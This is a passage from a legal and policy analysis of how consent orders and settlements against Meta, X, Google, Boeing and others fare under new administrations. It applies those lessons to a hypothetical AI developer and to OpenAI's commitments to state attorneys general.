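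Meta's argument would cause particular trouble in AI. Suppose Larkspur agreed in 2026 to audits designed for that year's models. If the settlement were a fixed bargain, the FTC could not update the audits in 2030 without Larkspur's consent, even if they no longer tested for the most serious risks. But a company that expects the FTC to keep adding terms has less reason to settle. A decree could reduce this problem by scheduling reviews of its technical requirements in advance, so that both sides know which terms may change.

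Ferguson, who became chairman ten days later, agreed that the agency could change a consent order without the company's permission. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he differed mainly on why the proceeding was not an illegal attempt to enforce the old order. He wrote that only a court can compel a company to obey an order or fine it for disobeying, and that changing the terms does neither. The commissioners did not decide whether the facts justified the 2023 proposal.

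### Who controls Meta's order now?

While the FTC considered these arguments, Meta was also fighting in court. The 2020 settlement had two parts. A federal judge, Timothy Kelly, entered a short order that made Facebook pay the $5 billion and consent to new FTC terms. Those terms were in a longer attached document, which the FTC then issued as its own order.

In November 2023 Judge Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that he had no power over the attached terms because he had never ordered Facebook to follow them. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2024) refused to halt the FTC's proceeding in Meta's separate constitutional case. The judges rejected the contract argument, reasoning that "there is no contract", only an administrative order.

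A different panel of the same court gave Meta a partial victory in May 2025. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, called Kelly's order "essentially a contract" and held that it included the attached terms. The documents were ambiguous, so he relied on Kelly's opinion approving the settlement. In it, Kelly had described the order as imposing those terms and warned Facebook that he could punish further violations. The panel sent the case back to Kelly to decide whether the FTC could still change the terms on its own.

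The case has moved slowly since then. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that Kelly's case was on hold from August to December 2025 and that Meta filed new arguments in February 2026. Meta complained of losing "the forum for which it bargained", according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. In April the Trump administration defended the power that Biden's FTC had claimed, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government argued that Meta knew when it settled that the law let the FTC change its orders. At a hearing on 12 November, Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court had exclusive control of the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling is known.

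If Meta wins, a future FTC would need a judge's approval to tighten the order or to release Meta from it, whether the administration was hostile to the company or friendly. The FTC could perhaps justify stricter terms by showing, as in *United Shoe*, that the existing ones had failed. If the government wins, three commissioners, or fewer if there are vacancies, could tighten or loosen the order, although Meta could appeal a change it opposed.

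### X asks to be released

Twitter's first order followed break-ins in 2009, when hackers got into its internal systems and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The company had to set up a security program and have it assessed. From May 2013 to September 2019, it used phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security to target advertisements at them. The government sued over this in 2022, and Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order that added a privacy program and let FTC staff demand documents within 14 days.

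Elon Musk had agreed to buy Twitter a month before that order and completed the purchase in October. In July 2023 the company, now X, asked a federal court in California for relief from the order and for protection from the FTC's demands. The judge refused that November.

On 15 May 2026 X tried the FTC instead. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) asks the agency to cancel the order, or at least to end it by 31 December, before X has to begin preparing for another assessment. X says that the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022 and gives several reasons to end it:

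- **The company has changed.** Musk replaced its leaders, and nobody responsible for the old failures still works there. X compares itself to DC Comics, whose predecessor was under an FTC order that the agency lifted in 1995.
- **The order has done its job.** An outside assessor found no material breach between May 2023 and May 2025, and X says that privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere would make it keep its safeguards anyway.
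- **The original claim was wrong.** In a private lawsuit over the same conduct, a California appeals court held in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed the advertising use.
- **Officials can abuse the order.** In December 2022 FTC staff asked X to identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal documents. X argues that a future FTC could use the same powers to punish it for the opinions on its platform.
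- **The order slows American AI.** X says compliance takes up engineers' time, and it cites the White House's AI Action Plan and the Rytr decision. X belongs to the same group of companies as xAI, which develops the Grok models.

Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, replies for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a company should not escape its privacy duties by changing its name. The order covers Twitter's "successors and assigns", and Musk had five months to read it before completing the purchase. The change of leadership can also be used to argue for the order as well as against it. By X's own account, its chief privacy, information security and compliance officers all resigned within two weeks of the takeover, which might make outside supervision more useful.

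The California ruling is X's best argument that the order had no legal basis. But the FTC was not a party to that lawsuit, which concerned state law, and California's Supreme Court has agreed to review part of it. The FTC complained that Twitter told people it wanted their phone numbers for security, and a sentence about marketing elsewhere in a long privacy policy does not obviously correct that impression.

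The AI argument is weaker. X names no product that the order stopped, and $17 million over four years is little for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) points out that Grok trains on American users' posts by default, which the order has not prevented. It was unlikely to, because its definition of protected data excludes information that users intend to make public.

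X's complaint about abuse deserves more attention from people who want long orders for AI developers. A 20-year order gives investigative powers to future administrations, any of which could use them to harass a developer over its politics or its models' answers. Limiting those powers to documents about security and requiring a judge's approval would reduce that risk, but would also slow legitimate investigations.

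MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that Iowa and 11 other states support X's petition. MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026) reports that Democratic senators Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden oppose it and wrote to Ferguson that X had not "even come close to showing" that the order was obsolete or unfair.

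The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July. Its 120-day deadline for a decision passed around 12 September, but no decision is known as of early December, and the order stays in force until the commissioners vote. Musk was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, so the delay is notable for a company with allies in government.

In June 2026 Ferguson voiced doubts about 20-year terms, which gave X some reason for hope. But he said the test for amending an order was whether it was "lawless", and most of X's petition argues instead that its order is unnecessary. The FTC could act on his doubts by ending the order early, without endorsing X's account of the law.

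### What the outside assessors missed

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook under the 2012 order and reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. The assessor either did not find out about this or did not think it counted against the controls.

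The other breaches also came to light outside the required assessments. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, exposed Google's Safari workaround in February 2012, before the company's first assessment was due. Twitter discovered its own misuse of phone numbers, which had gone on for more than six years while assessors were supposed to report every two years. But Twitter's first order required an assessment of security, and an assessor could have found that the phone numbers were safe from hackers without checking how the advertising department used them.

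The FTC tried to fix these weaknesses in Facebook's 2020 order, which required the assessor to test the controls itself instead of relying mainly on what managers said. The FTC also had to approve the choice of assessor. The first report under the new rules, covering October 2020 to April 2021, identified gaps that the FTC said posed substantial risks to the public. That is only one report, but it suggests that the new rules made assessors more useful. However, the rules could not make anyone act quickly. The FTC took two years to propose changes in response, and the dispute over its power to make them has lasted even longer.

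An assessor can also face pressure from the government. Ernst & Young was Twitter's assessor until it resigned in early 2023. One of its partners, David Roque, testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work had started. FTI Consulting replaced Ernst & Young and produced the favorable reports that X now relies on. The FTC had good reason to worry about a company that had just lost its compliance leaders, but an auditor's report is weaker evidence if the auditor knows which findings the regulator expects.

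Larkspur's decree should therefore describe the audit in some detail. If the auditors may only review documents that the company selects, they could keep approving weak security until someone steals a model. The decree could instead require them to attempt a break-in and send the results to the court as well as to the company and the government, so that a new administration could not easily ignore a bad report.

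### Did the companies behave better?

The record is discouraging. According to the government, all three companies broke their first orders, Google within months and Twitter starting about two years in. In July 2020, nine years into an order meant to prevent such break-ins, hackers again got into Twitter's internal systems and took over famous accounts, including Obama's, to promote a bitcoin scam.

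The penalties were also small relative to revenue. Google's equalled about five hours of its revenue in the year before its settlement, Twitter's 11 days and Facebook's a month. The earlier calculation about Larkspur suggests that companies will not make expensive changes if they expect penalties this small.

Other authorities have since gone much further against Meta. In August 2026 it settled with 29 states that had accused its platforms of addicting and harming children, promising as much as $17.1 billion and major changes to Facebook and Instagram (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The lies included statements made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when an order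 already prohibited Facebook from making such statements. Neither case shows how well Meta has followed the stricter 2020 terms.

It is hard to know how the companies would have behaved without the orders. The FTC imposed the orders because the companies had already been in trouble. Regulators and journalists also watched them more closely than their competitors, so more of their failures became public.

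The clearest benefit of the first orders was to make the next violation expensive. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so without the 2012 order it would have had no basis for a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. That penalty may also have influenced other companies. In its July 2019 complaint, the government criticized Facebook for using phone numbers, provided by users for security, in advertising. Twitter stopped the same practice that September and told the public in October. The timing could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Twitter's engineers or lawyers had read the complaint and checked their own systems.

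In one well-documented case, an order changed what a company did. Khan told Congress in February 2024 that the FTC had learned from its questions about journalists that Musk had instructed staff to give an outside writer unlimited access to everything at Twitter. Longtime security employees feared that this would expose private user data and break the order, so they had colleagues look up the material for the writers instead. The order helped because employees knew what it required and were willing to resist their new owner.

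## What happened to federal cases that a new administration inherited?

Officials of both parties supported the FTC's orders against Facebook, Google and Twitter, so those orders are a weak test of how a new administration treats orders it dislikes. Justice Department lawsuits are a better test because they often last longer than a presidential term, and incoming officials have sometimes wanted to drop one or settle it on lenient terms.

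Five well-known sets of cases concern police departments, Boeing, Microsoft, the cigarette companies and Google's search engine. They drew attention because they were large and often politically divisive, so they are not a random sample. Many routine decrees pass from one administration to the next without anyone writing about them.

### Police decrees signed just before an inauguration

A 1994 law lets the attorney general sue a police force that routinely violates people's rights. Many of these suits end in a consent decree, under which an outside monitor reports to a judge for years. The monitor does much the same job as Larkspur's auditors, although the defendant is a city with elected leaders.

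Baltimore signed a consent decree with the Justice Department on 12 January 2017, eight days before President Trump first took office. The department had investigated the city's police after Freddie Gray died of injuries he suffered in custody. Judge James Bredar had not yet approved the decree when Jeff Sessions, the new attorney general, ordered a review of all such agreements. On 3 April, three days before a public hearing, the government asked Bredar for a 90-day delay.

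The city opposed the delay, and Bredar refused it. He wrote that "the time for negotiating the agreement is over" and that the two sides had bound themselves by signing. At the hearing, a government lawyer told him that Sessions had grave concerns about the decree. Bredar entered it the next day, and much of it was still in force when Trump returned to office in 2025. But the government had asked only for a delay and never tried to drop the case, so we don't know what Bredar would have done if it had.

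Trump's second administration was bolder. The Justice Department had spent years investigating the police in Louisville and Minneapolis, where officers killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. In Baltimore, the decree was signed five months after the department issued its findings. The same step took almost 19 months in Minneapolis and 21 in Louisville, so both cities signed only after Trump had won the 2024 election. Louisville signed on 12 December 2024 and Minneapolis on 6 January 2025.

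Neither judge had approved a decree by Inauguration Day. The new administration asked both judges to pause, and they did. On 21 May 2025 it asked them to dismiss the cases with prejudice, so that no later administration could revive them. It also closed investigations of six other police forces and withdrew the findings, arguing that its predecessors had treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the department's civil rights division, said that such decrees took control of policing away from local communities.

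The judge in Minneapolis dismissed that case within a week, and the Louisville judge did the same at the end of the year. Louisville's mayor had promised to carry out many of the reforms anyway and to hire a monitor, but a later mayor can abandon that plan without a judge's approval.

Minneapolis has less freedom because in March 2023 it signed a separate settlement with Minnesota's Department of Human Rights, which had run its own investigation. A state judge approved the settlement that July, and the federal dismissal did not affect it. The settlement covers many of the same subjects as the federal decree, including the use of force and traffic stops, and an outside evaluator checks the city's progress.

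This is close to a natural experiment, since one police force signed two similar agreements and only the state settlement survived. Two differences could each explain why it lasted. A court had approved it well before the election, and the officials responsible for it did not answer to the president.

Chicago's police came under a federal court decree because Illinois's attorney general was willing to pursue one when the federal government no longer was. The Obama administration published damning findings about the police a week before it left office, but Sessions, the new U.S. attorney general, did not seek a decree. The state sued the city in August 2017 and negotiated a decree with it. The federal government, which was not a party, filed a statement opposing the decree, but a federal judge approved it in January 2019, two years after the findings.

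In 2025 the second Trump administration also joined Albuquerque, Seattle and New Orleans in asking judges to end police decrees that were more than ten years old, and all three judges agreed. The cities had made real progress, and Biden's officials had already supported reducing oversight in Seattle and New Orleans, so politics may have changed only the timing. It changed the timing noticeably in New Orleans, where the decree ended ten months into a planned two-year period of lighter supervision. The city had asked for release on its own in 2022, but the Justice Department opposed the request and it did not succeed.

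### How Boeing avoided a monitor

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading regulators about a software system involved in both. On 7 January 2021, 13 days before President Biden's inauguration, the Justice Department signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing. The agreement required the company to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to improve its compliance program for three years, but it did not require an independent monitor.

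Biden's officials kept the agreement and defended it in court. The victims' families challenged it in December 2021 because prosecutors had not consulted them. Judge Reed O'Connor found that this had violated the families' rights, but he attributed the violation to legal error and refused to undo the agreement, according to ch-aviation. An appeals court then rejected the families' challenge as premature.

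In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations, which allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

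The families thought this was too lenient. O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024, partly because it gave him too little say over the monitor and included a clause about diversity in choosing one. He sent the two sides back to negotiate. No plea was in place when the government changed hands six weeks later.

O'Connor scheduled a trial for June 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice reached a new deal with Boeing on 29 May, and O'Connor cancelled the trial on 2 June, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. The deal was a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop a charge in return for conditions. It was worth $1.1 billion, including the same fine, the same $455 million for safety and compliance, and about $445 million for the families. The new officials kept most of the money but gave up the conviction and the monitor, and let Boeing hire a compliance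 consultant instead.

Prosecutors justified the change by pointing out that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely (McGraw Hill, *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case*, 2026). That risk is a good reason to settle most cases, but it is less persuasive here because Boeing had been willing to plead guilty to the same charge ten months earlier and had accepted a statement of facts in 2021 that prosecutors could have used at trial.

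O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers, but that he had no authority to reject it. Under case law, he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

The families appealed and lost. On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the department had not violated their rights under the federal law on crime victims. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), their lawyer complained that in 2023 the court had said their challenge came too early and now said it came too late. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that in May the court refused to rehear the case,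 saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. No later ruling is known.

O'Connor turned down a monitor because he would have had too little control over the appointment, and the case ended without one. Accepting the plea might not have kept a monitor in place, though, because the monitor would have answered mainly to prosecutors. In 2025 the department released the mining company Glencore early from the monitors required by its 2022 plea. Larkspur's auditors would be more likely to stay in place if only a judge could dismiss them.

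### The states that would not settle with Microsoft

The Clinton administration and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows operating system monopoly. After a long trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split in two but suspended the order while Microsoft appealed. The appeal was still undecided when President George W. Bush took office in January 2001.

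In June the appeals court unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law. It also cancelled the breakup and took the case away from Jackson, who had been talking to journalists about it. In September the Justice Department said it would no longer seek a breakup and dropped a separate claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows. The department settled in November.

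The election probably played some part in the government's decision to stop seeking a breakup of Microsoft, and many people blamed it. But the appeals court had made a breakup much harder to win, and a Democratic administration might also have given up on it. The new officials had more freedom in choosing the terms of the settlement, which barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share technical information so that other firms' products could work with Windows. A committee of three experts would check compliance.

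Nine of the states signed the federal settlement, but nine others and the District of Columbia refused and went to trial over the remedy. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled on both the settlement and the separate case on 1 November 2002. She approved the settlement on the condition that she could issue further orders on her own initiative. Those that had refused it got a judgment that was little stronger. Only Massachusetts appealed, and it lost in 2004.

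At that point the states seemed to have achieved very little, but their main contribution came later. Microsoft was years late in producing usable technical documents, and in 2006 it agreed to extend its duty to share them by two years. Most of the other terms were due to expire in November 2007. A group of states asked for five more years, while the Justice Department argued that no extension was necessary.

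In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended those terms by two years. She reasoned that the delay was extreme and unforeseen, and that the parts of the judgment were supposed to operate together. In 2009 the parties agreed to another 18 months, so oversight of Microsoft ended in May 2011. Without the states, most of it would have ended three and a half years earlier, since the federal government had not asked for more.

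### Cigarette companies under five changes of president

In September 1999 the Clinton administration sued the largest cigarette companies under the federal racketeering law, for conspiring over decades to deceive the public about smoking. It wanted them to hand over $280 billion in past profits. The case had barely started when Bush took office. His attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced in June 2001 that the government would try to settle. The talks failed, and the Justice Department took the case to trial in September 2004.

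During the trial, an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law only lets judges prevent future violations, which ruled out the $280 billion the government had sought. The government's fallback was a program to help people quit smoking. Its own expert had proposed spending $130 billion over 25 years, but in closing arguments in June 2005, the government asked for $10 billion over five years.

Sharon Eubanks, who led the government's trial team, later said that political appointees had forced the cut on her. The department's internal ethics office investigated and accepted the appointees' explanation that a larger demand might not survive the appeals court's ruling. Both accounts are plausible, and the appointees may have had more than one motive. Judge Gladys Kessler then let six public health groups join the case to argue for stronger remedies.

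Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006. She banned misleading labels such as "light" and "low tar", made the companies publish internal documents, and ordered them to issue corrective statements about smoking. She did not order a program to help smokers quit because she thought the appeals court's ruling prevented it. The government's decision to reduce its request for such a program from $130 billion to $10 billion therefore probably made no difference, although the government could not have known that at the time.

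The companies fought the judgment for years. After Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, they asked Kessler to cancel her order, arguing that the new regulation would prevent further fraud. She refused because companies that had ignored earlier laws might ignore this one too, and the appeals court agreed in 2012. An AI developer that had deceived people for decades could expect a similar answer if it asked a court to lift an order because Congress had created an AI regulator.

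They also argued over the wording of the corrective statements, which did not appear on television and in newspapers until November 2017, eleven years after the judgment. Signs in about 220,000 stores followed in 2023 and stayed up until June 2025. By then the presidency had changed hands five times since the government filed the case. The judgment's durability mattered less than it sounds, because delay helped the companies. If Larkspur could put off its first audit for eleven years, the models its auditors were supposed to check would have changed almost entirely.

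### The Google judgment and its rules for AI

The first Trump administration and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 for illegally keeping its monopoly in online search. Another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit two months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Biden's Justice Department took the case to trial in 2023. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by paying companies such as Apple to make it the exclusive default search engine. These payments had reached $26.3 billion a year.

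The court had not yet decided on a remedy when the government changed again. In November 2024 Biden's officials had asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Trump's officials kept that request in March 2025 but dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, a retreat on AI in a case they otherwise supported. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* presents the result as a victory begun by the first Trump administration and completed by the second, and barely mentions that the trial took place under Biden.

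Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He applied a test from the Microsoft case, under which a more drastic remedy requires stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December, instead limits Google's contracts and requires it to share search data and results with qualifying competitors.

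The judgment also covers generative AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, including Google's Gemini app. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store, or pay them to keep competing chatbots off their phones. AI companies that plan to compete in search can apply for Google's data if they meet security standards. May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta refused Google the looser terms it wanted for its AI products, reasoning that Google might otherwise repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

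None of these terms makes Gemini safer, and a judgment about competition could even speed up the race between developers. But it is a federal court order that covers a leading developer's AI products, and its drafters took some trouble over what happens if one government loses interest:

- **Length.** The judgment lasts six years from February 2026, so it will outlast the current presidential term by three years.
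- **Early release.** It can end early by notice if Google, the federal government and a committee of states from the second lawsuit all agree that competition no longer needs it. The federal government can still ask Mehta to change it, but it cannot use this shortcut alone.
- **Enforcement.** Any of the plaintiff states can act against a breach, after consulting the federal government and the committee.
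- **Old breaches.** For four years after the judgment expires, any plaintiff with evidence of an earlier violation can ask the court to impose the terms for at least another four years.

The last term is a good safeguard against non-enforcement. If the officials in charge from 2029 ignored violations, the next administration could still act on them until early 2036. Larkspur's decree could include a similar clause.

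Other parts depend more on politics. A five-member technical committee can inspect Google's source code and interview its staff at Google's expense. The federal government chooses the chair, the states choose one member, Google chooses another, and those three choose the other two. The chair's first term is three years, so it should end in early 2029, just after the next presidential inauguration, and the new administration can then choose someone else.

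The judgment's future is uncertain because both sides have appealed. Google did so in January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argued on Google's behalf that people use its search engine because they want to. The Justice Department and the states appealed in February, asking for a ban on payments for default placement, but did not appeal the decision on Chrome. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that the ban is urgent because AI products now threaten Google's dominance and Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress them.

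The order applies during the appeal, though its most demanding parts have been slow to start. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing because it was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Law360, *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*). Google has also complained that the government's proposed measures go further than Mehta intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), and no decision is known.

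### Three explanations for survival

A case might be protected from a new government if a court had already entered the order, the two sides had gone to trial, or someone besides the federal government could enforce the result. The table shows where each case stood on the day the new administration took over.

| Case and handover | Had a court entered the order? | Had there been a trial? | Was there a second enforcer? | What happened afterward |
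|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore police, 2017 | No, but both sides had signed | No | No | The judge entered the decree |
| Louisville police, 2025 | No, but both sides had signed | No | No | The government dropped the case |
| Minneapolis police, federal decree, 2025 | No, but both sides had signed | No | No | The government dropped the case |
| Minneapolis police, state settlement, 2025 | Yes | No | The state held it | It stayed in force |
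| Albuquerque, Seattle and New Orleans police, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Judges ended the decrees at both sides' request |
| Boeing, 2021 | No; prosecutors held the agreement | No | No | New officials kept the agreement |
| Boeing, 2025 | No; the judge had rejected the plea | No | No; the families could only object | A deal with no conviction or monitor |
| Microsoft, 2001 | Yes, but suspended during the appeal | Yes | Yes, the states | No breakup; limits on conduct until 2011 |
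| Tobacco, 2001 | No | Not yet | No | A trial, then a judgment in 2006 |
| Google, 2021 | No | Not yet | Yes, the states | New officials took the case to trial |
| Google, 2025 | No, only a ruling that Google broke the law | Yes | Yes, the states | A judgment in December 2025 |

Having a court enter a decree protects it less than lawyers might hope. Federal officials had to ask a judge before they could release Seattle or New Orleans from their decrees, but the judges agreed. Several cases also survived without court entry. Still, Louisville and Minneapolis are a strong warning against leaving a signed decree awaiting court entry when a new administration takes office.

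The trials seem to have achieved more, because Microsoft, the cigarette companies and Google all ended up under long court orders. A trial leaves a public record that the company broke the law, and officials who then abandon the case have to explain why. But the government tends to try cases that it thinks are strong, so the evidence explains some of this success. Trials also did little to secure the harshest remedies. Microsoft was not broken up, the cigarette companies did not have to give up $280 billion, and Google did not have to sell Chrome. In each case judges had ruled against the remedy, regardless of what the new officials wanted.

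The best evidence that a second enforcer helps comes from Minneapolis and the 2008 Microsoft extension. In both cases, the federal government wanted less oversight and a state secured more. In the Google case, the states have filed their own brief asking for stronger remedies, according to MLex's *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough* (2026). That case does not test the value of a second enforcer yet, because the Justice Department is asking for much the same thing.

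Bush's officials chose to continue the tobacco case to trial, and Biden's chose to keep the Boeing agreement and pursue Google. None of the three features explains those choices. A decree that the Justice Department negotiated with Larkspur alone, without a trial or a state as co-plaintiff, would depend heavily on the next administration also choosing to continue.

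## How secure are the promises OpenAI made to state attorneys general?

OpenAI made its most detailed safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so a presidential election does not change who can enforce them. It made these commitments in October 2025, when it needed the two officials to let it reorganize, and no court approved the commitments. Ten states, including California, have since sued the company.

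### Why two state officials could hold up the deal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a business, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and turn the nonprofit into an ordinary charity working in areas such as health care and education.

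The law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the main asset of OpenAI's nonprofit was control of a very valuable company. If the directors gave up that control for too little, the people the charity exists to help generally could not sue. State law gives that job to the attorney general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are based elsewhere.

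Either official could have asked a judge to block the restructuring. Even a failed lawsuit would have been expensive for OpenAI, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could invest less if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and received about 26% of its shares, worth roughly $130 billion. Under the original plan, the nonprofit's stake was reportedly about $30 billion, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticized that plan.

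The attorneys general lost much of this leverage when the deal closed on 28 October 2025. Reversing the deal would mean taking rights away from investors who have paid for them, and it would be harder still after the stock market listing that OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. A threat to undo the restructuring is therefore hard to believe, like the threat to leave houses in a flood plain unprotected. But both officials still have their ordinary powers over charities, and their successors will too.

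### What California got in writing

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office has 28 numbered paragraphs. Most of those on safety specify who makes decisions at OpenAI and what those people may consider. None requires a particular test or an outside audit like Larkspur's.

Under the strictest paragraph, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, or corporate charter, must require directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Few companies accept a rule like this, but it would be hard to prove that a director had broken it. A director who votes to release a risky model can say, perhaps sincerely, that humanity will benefit from it, or that OpenAI cannot carry out its mission if it falls behind less careful competitors.

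A second set of terms protects the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend the Group's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

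The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain changes. These include a change of control or mission at OpenAI Group, and any cut in the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. However, the attorney general cannot veto a change, so if he objects, he has those 21 days to persuade OpenAI or to ask a judge to intervene.

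The MOU also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year and to make senior executives available to the attorney general's office every quarter. The San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes. The MOU has no end date and "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties".

Those last clauses would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the MOU was never a contract. OpenAI would have a better argument about individual terms, which the MOU calls "Representations" that the company would implement as part of the restructuring. It could claim that some of them described the new structure as of October 2025 and did not promise to keep it forever. The MOU also sets no penalty for a breach. California would rarely lose money when OpenAI broke a term, so the state's lawyers would probably ask a court to order OpenAI to keep its promise instead of seeking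 damages.

### How Delaware's version differs

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after reviewing the restructuring for a year with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank. The commitments she announced largely match California's, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of major governance changes.

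Delaware's statement of no objection mainly announces what Attorney General Jennings has decided not to do, so it is a less natural basis for a contract suit than the MOU. The Delaware Department of Justice did not mention a termination clause or an agreed court in its announcement. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings would probably rely on her general power over charities. That power may be more useful in Delaware than elsewhere, because the state's law governs both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and its judges specialize in disputes over directors' conduct.

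OpenAI's promises are also more secure because the two deals overlap. If a future California attorney general released OpenAI from the MOU, the company would still owe Delaware the same main commitments.

### What a later attorney general could undo

A new California attorney general could end the MOU by signing a document with OpenAI. No judge would have to approve, and the MOU doesn't require either side to tell the public first. The new attorney general could also stop using the MOU by skipping the quarterly meetings and letting each 21-day period run out. How much of the deal remained would then depend on where OpenAI had written each promise.

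| Promise | Where it is | Who could change it | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | Corporate charter, through a special class of shares | The Foundation's board, by accepting an amendment or giving up the shares | 21 days' notice |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Corporate charter | OpenAI Group's board and shareholders, in some cases only with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice if the mission itself changes |
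| The committee can halt a release | A 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | The two boards | Advance notice of material changes to its authority |
| Annual reports, regular meetings and a second director who serves only the Foundation | The MOU | OpenAI and the attorney general together | A say in any change |

The terms in the corporate charter would stay in force even if both attorneys general lost interest, but the people who run OpenAI could change them. The MOU lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special shares, and several protections last only as long as the Foundation holds those shares. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the directors decided to give up control, an attorney general who thought they were betraying the charity could sue them, but one who had lost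 interest would not.

The charter is also hard to enforce. Shareholders can sue directors who violate it, but few would complain that the directors had cared too much about profit. The Foundation could object as a shareholder, but its own directors would often be the people who had made the decision. So the charter can outlast a friendly attorney general, but someone still has to be willing to enforce it, and the attorneys general are the most likely to do so.

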